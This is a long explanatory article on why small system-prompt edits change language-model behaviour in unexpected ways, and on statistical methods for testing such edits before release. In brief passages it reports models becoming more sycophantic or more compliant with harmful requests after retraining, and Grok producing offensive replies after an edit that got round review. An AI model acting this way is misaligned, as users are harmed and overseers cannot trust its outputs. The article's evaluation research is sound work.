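In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, and averaged the activations for each role. Just 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction ran from roles like ghost and bard to roles like reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant was near the reviewer and consultant end. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that end, the models more readily took on other identities.

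If many traits depend on the same few directions, an edit about one trait could change others. For example, a line that makes the assistant more dramatic may also make it less careful. But those directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text, and an edit could also affect behavior through that variation.

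### How a prompted character differs from a retrained one

A prompt edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, so evidence from retraining may not carry over to it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared prompting with retraining using 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, then checked whether it rated the character's mistaken beliefs as closer to true.

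When a system prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B a character, the model answered as that character in every test of its identity. Measurements inside the model still classed the character's false beliefs as false, though slightly less strongly than other false claims on the same topics. Retraining on narrowly harmful examples had a larger effect. On a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1, it raised the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. Training on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

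A persona line can therefore change what a model says without changing much of what it represents as true. This suggests that the correct information is still available to the model even when it gives the user a wrong answer. However, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that a model's default persona continues to influence its behavior under the more specific persona set by a system prompt. In its tests, an instruction in the system prompt constrained the model's default behavior but did not fully override it. If this proposal is right, the same line in a prompt will have different effects on two models whose defaults differ.

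### How far a change in one trait carries to others

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured side effects more systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, such as risk-taking, sycophancy and caring about the user. They increased one trait at a time, using a system prompt, examples in the prompt or two kinds of retraining, and had a language model score the answers for all 24.

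On average, the other traits shifted about a quarter as much as the targeted one. The ratio was between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method, including system prompts. Some of this spillover is unsurprising, because traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap in meaning. The average also ignores the direction of each change, so random variation adds to it. And these prompts were written to produce a trait, which is a bigger change than softening one sentence about tone.

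The traits fell into three clusters that were similar in all three models tested. One cluster contained narcissism, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. This somewhat supports persona inference, since several of these traits also occur together in people.

The resemblance to people is limited. When Hunter and colleagues retrained models to be more cooperative, the models became less agreeable, showed less concern for the user and complied more often with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would predict. The researchers call the persona account "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

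The wording of a persona also matters. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a character at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and recorded how this shifted the choice between two answers in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In all six models where they tested a reworded prompt, a pattern of effects learned from the old wording predicted the new answers less well than a pattern learned from the new wording. Changing only the examples in the prompt often worsened the predictions less. Rewording the description should have made little difference if the models simply inferred a character from its meaning.

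### Features that occurred together in training

Learned association can explain why wording matters even when the meaning stays the same. Companies assemble the data for the later stages of training from many collections, each meant to teach one behavior, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models also learn to treat accidental features of each collection as cues for its behavior.

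Researchers traced several cases of unexpected behavior in Tülu 3 to its training data, which its developers have published in full. Tülu sometimes answered with code without being asked, particularly when the request used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of programming tasks. Tülu had come to associate the word, a formal way of saying "explain", with answers that contain code.

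A second test is closer to an ordinary formatting edit. Tülu's training data included tasks that began with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and called for very short answers. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had not trained on Tülu's data, barely changed. A heading that looks neutral can therefore make a model skip the reasoning, but only if the model learned in training to associate that heading with short answers.

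Murray and colleagues also showed that training data can cause such failures. About 250 training examples asked when a person had invented something that they hadn't invented, and the correct reply said so. Tülu extended these denials to real inventions, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. False denials became rarer when they trained models with fewer of these examples or added questions about real inventions.

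Commercial models have similar quirks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never when the question began with "Would" or put parentheses around the sum. Marks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case and suggest that the model combines two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who suspects a trick question and one who knows arithmetic. But parentheses have nothing to do with anyone's character, so a learned association seems more likely. Confirming this would require Anthropic's training data. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which rewordings cause the error.

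They found most of their failures without a system prompt. When they repeated the search on Claude models with Anthropic's full published prompts, the failures were much rarer and harder to reproduce. The prompts describe the intended behavior in detail, which may have helped the models choose it. The extra text may also have made requests look less like the short examples in the training data. In a separate test with Tülu, almost any earlier conversation reduced the false denials, even one made up of more denials.

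If length itself suppresses these failures, shortening a prompt could bring some of them back, whatever the deleted text was about, but nobody has tested this. Murray and colleagues placed the triggering words in the user's message, so we don't know how strongly one word inside a long system prompt would act as a cue.

### Instructions that compete for processing

The competition explanation has the least support from measurements inside models. Qi and colleagues' attention measurements don't show whether the constraints caused the errors. Usama and Chang tested their prompts one at a time, so they could not see whether two instructions interfere with each other. Format prompts altered nearly half the layers, but a layer can change without losing anything the task needs.

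Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect support in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. They gave three small open models the same input with different prompts. In one case, the input was a claim to check and the prompt told the model to look for evidence against it. Changing the prompt changed the models' verdicts and the evidence they selected. An instruction can therefore make some of the input more influential, presumably at the expense of the rest. The researchers measured only the models' output, so their results are evidence of a shift in priorities, not of limited processing capacity.

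### Which edits each explanation predicts

If edits spread through persona inference, lines about character, tone and goals should spread more than incidental facts. Consistent with this, Järviniemi and colleagues found that goals affected agents' behavior far more than dates or tag names did. But persona inference doesn't easily explain why the same warm prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's math score and raised Llama's, since a supportive friend should be equally good at math in both models.

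Learned association is consistent with such differences, because each company trains on different data. But it rarely helps a developer who is about to edit a prompt, because commercial training data is mostly secret. Even with Tülu's open data, Murray and colleagues usually started from a failure and worked backward to its cause.

The competition explanation leads to the narrower prediction that long or demanding instructions will do the most harm on hard tasks. GPT-4o-mini's decline as its JSON schema grew fits this prediction, but the improvement of some models on logic puzzles when they had to use a format contradicts it.

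Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of forecasting side effects, mainly those of retraining. Predictions based on how traits correlate in people had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the measured effects. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the trait definitions and test questions, reached about 0.35, and measurements of the same retraining on other models reached 0.71. For system prompts, the side effects in one model correlated with those in another at 0.83, although only two models were compared. Some of this agreement may come from general shifts that occur whichever trait a prompt targets. Even so, testing a prompt on a different model predicted its side effects better than any theory of why they spread.

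## Tracing a change in behavior to one line of the prompt

No theory yet reliably predicts which edits will change behavior elsewhere, so a team that suspects an edit has to measure its effect. This is difficult because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, and the effect of one line can depend on the lines around it.

### Comparing the old prompt with itself

The basic test is to run the old and new prompts twice each on the same items. The tester counts how many outcomes differ between the two old runs, between the two new runs, and between old and new runs. If old and new runs differ more than two runs of the same prompt do on average, the excess is evidence that the edit changed the model's behavior.

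Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, traced a change in a model judge's behavior to one line of its prompt. With each version of the prompt, GPT-4.1 compared the same two answers to each of 500 hard coding and math questions at temperature 0, and could prefer either answer or call a tie. The table shows what happened when Yorke changed the judge's instructions.

| Change to the prompt | Change in average score | Verdicts that differ, old vs. new | Old vs. old | New vs. new | Excess |
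|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

About a fifth of the verdicts changed between runs of the same prompt. A tester who compared one old run with one accuracy-first run would have seen 27% of the verdicts change, but three quarters of that much change would have occurred without the edit.

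The last row shows why both prompts need a second run. The judge was much steadier when it gave only a verdict, so subtracting only the old prompt's rate would give an excess of 20.5 points, while subtracting only the new prompt's rate would give 36.0. The verdict-only prompt also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole effect.

For an item that is either right or wrong, the excess has a simple meaning. Suppose the model gets the item right with probability p under the old prompt and q under the new one. Two old runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two new runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and an old and a new run with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

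excess = (p − q)²

An item that falls from 60% to 50% therefore adds only 1 point of excess, while one that falls from 90% to 10% adds 64. Counting changed items works well for finding a few items that changed completely, but a small decline spread over many items is easier to see in the average score.

### How much identical runs differ

Rates of run-to-run variation differ so widely that a team can't rely on a rate from someone else's test. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had three models write 150 calls to software tools, ten times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 2.7% of the items changed outcome at least once. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps with random sampling switched on. Two runs from the same starting prompt ended in different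 kinds of text about 35% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from how many items are close calls. In Yorke's test, a rerun changed 43% of the verdicts that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with a clear winner.

How often results change between identical runs also depends on the model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.4% of items changed between two runs overall, with none changing for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also notes that two runs aren't enough to distinguish an unstable model from a temporary problem at the service hosting it. Alternating requests between the old and new prompts would at least spread the effects of such a problem across both.

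Long agent tasks need the most repeated runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Results typically varied more from run to run within one pairing than the averages differed between pairings. When they compared pairings two at a time, using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

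*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates how many runs a comparison needs. An agent's total score on 500 software issues typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical runs. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs of each version. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point drop would take about 4 runs of each prompt.

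### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the sum of many numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

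A model's probabilities come from a huge number of such additions. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities from one minute to the next.

The difference is usually too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 are affected most. But one changed token becomes part of the input for everything after it. In a case from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, two runs on the same software issue were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole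 directory and fixed the problem.

A team that runs an open model on its own machines can remove this source of variation. According to *GYROval* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0. After the lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control this, so they have to measure the variation instead.

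Even if a model's outputs were deterministic, a single run could make an edit look like it had a real effect when it didn't. If two answers are almost equally likely, any edit can change which one the model gives.

### False alarms across many slices

Non-local effects can turn up anywhere, which is a reason to test many kinds of request. But every extra slice is another chance to be fooled. Suppose a team checks 40 slices after an edit that did nothing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. It should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one is

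1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of slices. With 40 slices, the team flags a slice only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme when the edit has no effect. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the slices overlap.

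Holm's version of the correction misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 40, the next with 0.05 / 39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Whether a difference counts as significant depends on how many comparisons the tester includes in the correction. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, compared an agent that had only tools with ten versions that also had components such as planning or memory. Six of the ten p-values in Liu's table are below 0.05. Applying Holm's correction to all ten leaves two significant, because the third smallest p-value, 0.008, is above 0.05 / 8. Liu applied the correction to a group of six comparisons, and four remained significant. A team should therefore decide which slices to count before it sees the results.

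The correction also makes small slices nearly useless. With one run of each prompt, a simple test assumes that each changed item is equally likely to be a recovery or a regression. Ten regressions and no recoveries then have a probability of 1 in 1,024, which only just passes the threshold for 40 slices. Muse and colleagues divided their 500 issues into more than 50 slices, so the average slice held fewer than ten issues and could not have passed even if every one had regressed.

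It takes less compute to use the wide search only to pick suspicious slices, then test those slices again with new runs of both prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an average of only 0.1 of the two expected false alarms would recur.

### Removing one line at a time

Once a team is confident that behavior has changed, it can look for the line responsible by removing parts of the prompt (ablation), as Anthropic and xAI did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example. The prompt stated the size of a puzzle and the speed of the people working on it, and told the model to convert the units and report a smaller number than it had calculated. The researchers removed each part in turn and sampled five answers.

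Removing the unit conversion changed all five answers, while removing the size and speeds changed only one. Without the size and speeds, the model had nothing to calculate from, but it guessed small numbers that usually matched the original answer. An ablation measures how much the output changes, which is a poor guide to how much the model needed the removed text.

The instruction to report a smaller number could affect the answer, but only when the prompt lacked the unit conversion. Removing the instruction from the original prompt changed nothing. When the conversion was missing, the model followed the instruction in one of five answers, giving 30 instead of the 60 it gave in the others.

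Removing or altering a line changes the prompt's wording as well as its content, and some answers will shift no matter what the line said. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares each meaningful change with a harmless paraphrase to account for this. Of 14 effects that stood out when compared with reruns of the same prompt, 12 did not stand out when compared with the paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference. Reruns are the right comparison for a team deciding whether to ship an edit, because the change will affect users whatever its cause. A paraphrase is the better control for testing whether a line's meaning caused the change.

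### When the effect of one line depends on another

An interaction is the part of two lines' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. To calculate it, a tester needs four scores:

interaction = score with both − score with A alone − score with B alone + score with neither

Here are two invented examples.

| Lines in the prompt | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
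| A alone | 80 | 74 |
| B alone | 79 | 74 |
| Both | 74 | 74 |
| Interaction | −5 | +6 |

In the first example, line A looks harmless when a developer tests it alone, since the score stays at 80. Line B alone lowers the score by 1 point. With both lines, the score is 74 instead of the 79 expected if their effects simply added, so the interaction is 74 − 80 − 79 + 80 = −5. If B is already in the prompt, adding A lowers the score by 5 points. This pattern would fit Anthropic's statement that its length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

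In the second example, either line alone lowers the score from 80 to 74, and both together lower it by the same amount. A developer who starts from the full prompt and removes only A or only B still gets 74, so one-at-a-time ablation would wrongly suggest that neither line lowers the score. Only removing both brings it back to 80. The positive interaction means only that adding the second line causes no further drop.

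When a long prompt asks for brevity in several places, removing one of those requests could easily leave the model's behavior unchanged, so that request would seem to have no effect. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of agents. When two agents do the same work, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to contribute.

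Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because they combine the errors of four scores instead of two. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points for a difference between two scores and 3 points for an interaction. An interaction of −5 points from single runs would therefore be weak evidence.

Many pairs of lines hardly interact. In Yorke's experiment, asking the judge to put accuracy first lowered the average score by 0.5 points, and removing the reasoning lowered it by 4.1. Together, the two changes lowered it by 4.0 points, compared with the 4.6 expected if their effects simply added up. That difference of about 0.6 points is smaller than the gap between two runs of the unchanged prompt.

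### Testing many lines at once

Each line can be in the prompt or out of it, so testing every combination of k lines takes 2ᵏ prompts. That is 8 for three lines, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty, not counting reruns.

Full tests are therefore limited to a few parts or to questions that take very little compute. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. Several of these are just instructions in the prompt. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, adding up the components' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's scores. This is weaker support for testing lines separately than it appears, because much of the 92% comes from the tools. Every combination with tools scored higher than every combination without them, and one large effect can hide interactions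 among the smaller ones.

Liu also found many cases in which a component that hurt in one combination helped in another. Some of these are probably noise. Scores varied by about 0.04 between runs with different random seeds, so an interaction calculated from four single runs would vary by about 0.08, and the 20 largest reversals start at just under 0.1.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, were able to test 8,192 prompts because they asked only "3+2=" and read the probability of the answer "5" directly. Each prompt contained one of seven instructions or none, and any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. The separate effects of the instructions and examples explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Since they tested every combination and did not sample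 the answers, nearly all of the rest must come from interactions among the instructions and examples.

When testing every combination of lines is impractical, a tester can run a balanced selection. Suppose a prompt has 15 lines and the tester can run only 16 versions of it. Testing the lines one at a time takes one version with none of them and 15 with one each, so the estimate of each line's effect compares only two scores. The tester could instead use 16 versions in which each line appears eight times, with each of the other lines appearing as often with it as without it. Each estimate then compares the average of eight scores with the average of eight others, which cuts its random error to about a third. Choosing the lines at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the features of their scenarios, achieves a similar balance when there are many prompts.

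Testing so few prompts requires assuming that interactions between lines are small, because the joint effect of two lines can look exactly like the separate effect of a third.

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, adapted this approach to prompts that can hold only a few of the candidate lines. They had 15 instructions for school math problems, such as "Think through this step by step" and "Keep your reasoning concise", and put exactly three in each prompt. They ran 21 of the 455 possible prompts, choosing them so that each instruction and each pair of instructions appeared about equally often. Each prompt contains three pairs, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The design can pick out instructions with large effects of their own, but it can't measure most interactions.

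### Dividing the effect among lines

Several recent methods measure a line's influence by its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the score when the line is added to the prompt, across every possible order of adding the lines. In the first invented example, adding A changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by −5 if it comes after B, so its value is −2.5. B's changes are −1 and −6, which average to −3.5. The two values add up to the full loss of 6 points. In the second example, each line gets −3, so this method attributes the loss to both lines, whereas ablation would find no effect from either.

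Exact values require a score for every combination. Noise in those scores also makes the values noisy, and *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the method's mathematical guarantees can fail when a model's outputs are random.

A Shapley value is also an average over prompts that the team may never use. In the second example, deleting A from the full prompt recovers none of the loss, even though A's value of −3 is half of it. The team therefore still has to run the exact prompt it intends to use before shipping a repair.

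## Choosing the tests a prompt edit needs

Tracing a change in behavior to one line can take thousands of runs, and a team that edits its prompt every week can't do that for every edit. It needs a policy for which tests to run before it releases an edit. The simplest policies are to test only the targeted behavior or to test everything. A team can also choose tests by the kind of edit or by how the model behaves in a few trial runs, and it can release the edit to a few users first.

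### Testing only the target, or testing everything

Many teams check only whether an edit did what they wanted. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build products on language models. Typically, a user ran into a failure, and someone added a rule to the prompt and quickly checked whether it worked. One interviewee had done little else for two months. This kind of check can't reveal a non-local effect. For example, Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code would have passed any test of whether the answers had become shorter. The approach is still sensible for building a prototype, and many small edits do no harm elsewhere.

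Running the whole test suite for every edit avoids guessing where side effects will appear, but it can be expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 runs for a suite of 50 scenarios. At $5 to $15 per run, Bhardwaj's figure for a complex task with a leading model, testing one edit would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

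Most teams could pay far less. Bhardwaj's experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents a run, so 5,000 runs would cost $150. The estimate also assumes that the team wants to detect a 10-point drop in each scenario separately. If the agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, about 200 runs of each prompt, or four per scenario, would usually detect a 10-point drop in the average across scenarios. That smaller test would miss a moderate decline in one scenario, but it would catch a collapse, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row.

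Bhardwaj saves more runs by checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping once it is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78%. A test can pass, fail or be inconclusive, so a team doesn't mistake a lack of evidence for a pass. Bhardwaj also compares summaries of the agent's steps, such as which tools it used. In one test, these summaries detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none. However, an agent can change its steps without doing worse work.

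The paper's claim of 100% savings is less useful for prompt edits because the savings come from analyzing recorded runs, and runs recorded with the old prompt can't show what the model will do with the new one.

### Why the number of changed words is a poor guide

The number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to how far its effects will spread, so it is risky to save money by testing small edits narrowly. The instruction that set Anthropic's length limit was only 22 words long. In the replayed revisions of mini-swe-agent, rewording the submission rules made more slices worse than a much larger rewrite of the command format did. Short persona prompts altered far more of a model's layers than slightly longer safety prompts did.

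*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that personas have broad effects. The researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas at a time, then compared its answers on 35 unrelated topics with its answers without the persona. On average, the answers differed reliably on 98.8% of the topics. However, the researchers had chosen personas that show clearly in open-ended answers, and the topics were mostly opinions and personality traits, so the result doesn't show that a persona would also affect, say, programming.

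The size of an edit can matter. Fan's long JSON schema lowered accuracy far more than a short one because it gave the model more to fill in. Using the same number of extra words to describe the fields might have had no effect.

The number of responses an edited line applies to is a better guide to the tests it needs. A line about tone, length or format applies to nearly every response, and a rule about when to stop work applies to every task an agent does. A line about a rarely used tool seldom applies. The next table lists suggested tests for each kind of edit, based on how widely the line applies and on side effects seen in experiments and incidents.

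| Edit | Side effects seen so far | Tests to add |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Worse code, more false stories accepted | Hard tasks, questions with false premises |
| Output format | Less reasoning, cut-off answers | Math and logic, checks that software can read the output |
| Tone or persona | More agreement with users' mistakes, changed accuracy, extremist replies | Wrong suggestions, provocative messages, factual questions |
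| Rule for stopping or submitting | Fewer tasks finished correctly | Whole agent tasks |
| Date, tag name or similar detail | Little on average | A small random sample of the suite |

Even this rule is weak. Researchers and companies chose the edits the table is based on, often because something had gone wrong, and nobody seems to have checked such a classification against a random sample of real edits. The same edit can also affect models differently, as when the warm prompt raised one model's math scores and lowered another's. Narrow lines can have side effects too. One agent apparently failed tasks because of short descriptions of skills it never opened.

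### Running a few items first

A team can also let the model's behavior with the new prompt determine which tests to run. This is the purpose of CASPER, the method that Muse and colleagues developed when they replayed the two mini-swe-agent revisions. It works in four steps:

1. The team runs every test item with the old prompt and keeps the agent's logs. A program calculates ten features of each run, such as how often the agent edited the same file.
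2. A search program divides the items into slices. It starts with random groupings, recombines them over thousands of rounds and keeps the best. In a good slice, the runs have similar features and nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.
3. After an edit, the team runs one to four items from each slice with the new prompt.
4. The program uses these runs to predict whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. It puts the slices it expects to be worse at the top of a list and orders them by how much the agent's behavior changed. The team then tests the slices at the top in full.

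The last step measures behavior with a model trained on the old logs to predict success from the ten features. If the predicted chance of success for a new run is much higher or lower than before, the slice moves up within its group. A second model, trained on earlier changes whose results are known, makes the prediction about the whole slice using only the change in the sampled items' failure rate and the share of the slice that the team has run.

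To measure the benefit, Muse and colleagues worked down each list and recorded what share of the worsened slices they had found at each point. The score is roughly the average of those shares, so it is higher when the worsened slices come early. For the revised submission rules, a random order scored 0.40 and CASPER scored 0.54 to 0.60, depending on how many items it ran per slice. For the new command format, a random order scored 0.43 and CASPER scored 0.54 to 0.61. Across both edits, CASPER scored 27% to 49% higher than a random order.

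The true gain may be smaller. A random order should average about 0.5 over a whole list, so its scores of 0.40 and 0.43 are oddly low, perhaps because the measure leaves out part of the list. Compared with 0.5, CASPER's gain would be 8% to 23%. Muse and colleagues also reported the best of 12 variants of their method for each revision, which somewhat overstates the results.

The trial runs use up much of the saving. Four items from each of 52 slices make 208 runs, 42% of the 500-item suite. Half of those slices held only five or six items, so four runs nearly settle whether one of them got worse. A random order makes no use of those results. A fairer baseline would rank the slices by the number of new failures in the sample, without analyzing the agent's behavior, but Muse and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

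CASPER also needs detailed logs of what the agent did, and someone has to write a program to interpret each agent's logs. Even two versions of mini-swe-agent needed different programs. The ten features describe software repair, the only kind of work Muse and colleagues tested the method on. A customer service assistant would need other features, such as how often it refuses a request or transfers a customer to a person.

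### Tests built from past work

CASPER orders tests that a team already has. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write tests from an agent's past successes and failures. The method protects the agent's skill files while another program keeps rewriting them.

Each skill has about eight tests. Some check the final answer, some check that the agent took a necessary step, and others check that it did not repeat an old mistake. If a new version of the skill passes them all, the program accepts it. If it fails more than half of them on points marked as critical, the program restores the old version. Otherwise, the model that proposed the edit has up to three tries to repair it.

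Checking a model's steps can catch damage that doesn't show in its answers. In one illustration, an edit makes a search skill rank passages better but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay the same whenever there are no duplicates, so tests of the answer pass. A test for the missing step fails, and the repair restores the step while keeping the better ranking.

Yi and colleagues checked the method on 600 edits, half of them harmful. It missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of the others. It did somewhat worse on 150 edits that had come up during their experiments, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85, compared with 0.90 on the first set.

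If only 50 of a team's 1,000 edits were harmful, the method's measured error rates mean it would catch about 45 of them but also reject 76 harmless ones, so most rejections would be mistakes. A person would have to review each rejection, though the tests could help. In a study of 18 graduate students in software engineering, reviewers who saw only the text of an edit judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 85% for those who also saw the tests.

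Yi and colleagues found that an old task that resembled one of the tests got worse after 4% of accepted edits, while a task that resembled none of them got worse after 18%. Good scores on any test suite are therefore much weaker evidence about requests the suite doesn't cover. They also compared fixed tests with tests that a model wrote anew for each attempted repair. With fixed tests, 9% of the repaired versions still made old tasks worse, compared with 24% when the model took the repair into account in writing the new tests. A team that rewrites its tests to suit an edit is likely to miss the harm the edit does.

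Checking the edits added about 14% to the cost of running the agent. The method is harder to apply to a system prompt, because a line about tone is present in every conversation, whereas each skill has a record of the tasks that used it. It also works less well when several files change together, and the share of harmful interactions it caught fell to 52% when five skills changed at once.

Reported failures are another source of tests. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a program that records the model's and tools' responses during an agent's failed run. Developers can rerun selected steps with new code while the program supplies the recorded responses for the rest. In a test of six failures, complete replays gave identical results 20 times in a row. After a prompt edit, a team has to run the model again, but can still use the recorded tool results as long as the model makes the same requests.

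A test built from a single failure is narrow. In Lee and Kahng's system, the developer explains why an answer was wrong, and a model writes similar cases for the developer to label. The labeled cases stay in the suite for later edits. In a study, 16 participants built larger and more varied test sets with this system than with a simpler one.

### Anthropic's and xAI's rules

After the length limit harmed Claude Code, Anthropic adopted a policy close to testing everything. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep removing lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. It also built tools that make prompt edits easier to review, and told its developers that lines written for a specific model should be sent only to that model.

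Edits that might make the model less capable also get a waiting period, an even broader set of evaluations and a gradual release. Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

The broader evaluations are the most promising of these rules, since a broader set revealed the 3% drop in April. Sending the line only to Opus 4.7 would have spared users of the older models. A waiting period may not have helped, because the line had already gone through weeks of internal testing. The extra precautions also depend on someone recognizing that an edit could make the model less capable, and a line about length may not have looked risky before April.

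xAI announced its own rules in May 2025, after an edit made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems missed. A review process already existed, but, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, whoever made the edit had managed to get around it.

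These rules govern who can edit the prompt and how quickly people notice a problem, but none of them involves testing what an edit does. Less than two months later, other code restored the old instructions that led to Grok's antisemitic replies. A review of the prompt file alone can miss text that other software adds, but a test of the complete text the model receives would include it.

### Releasing an edit in stages

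In a gradual release, some users get the new prompt while others keep the old one. A big advantage is that this tests the new prompt on real tasks, including ones no tester would have imagined. A change in the model or in the news affects both groups equally because they use the product at the same time.

A trial on live traffic exposes users to any harm before the team finds it, and it needs a lot of traffic to detect small effects. Suppose that 60% of sessions succeed with the old prompt and 57% with the new one. A team would need about 4,200 sessions with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would need a reliable way to tell which sessions succeeded. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If about one reply in 1,000 is toxic, a trial with 1,000 replies may well include no toxic replies.

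A gradual release is therefore a good last check on an edit that has passed other tests, but a poor substitute for those tests when a single bad answer could do serious harm.

### After the 80% cut to Claude Code's prompt

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic about how the company now edits the prompt. Shihipar said the team had cut it by 80% for its newest models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Older models still get the full version.

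The team removed examples because the newer models did better work without them. It also removed many prohibitions, which could confuse a model when they conflicted with a user's request. Wu described one rule that the team softened. It had required Claude to verify every change to a program's user interface, even when someone had asked for a quick fix to a few words. It now applies only to larger changes.

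A shorter prompt is easier to test in some ways. If a prompt shrinks from 100 lines to 20, a team needs 20 tests instead of 100 to check the effect of removing each line. The number of pairs of lines that might interact falls from 4,950 to 190.

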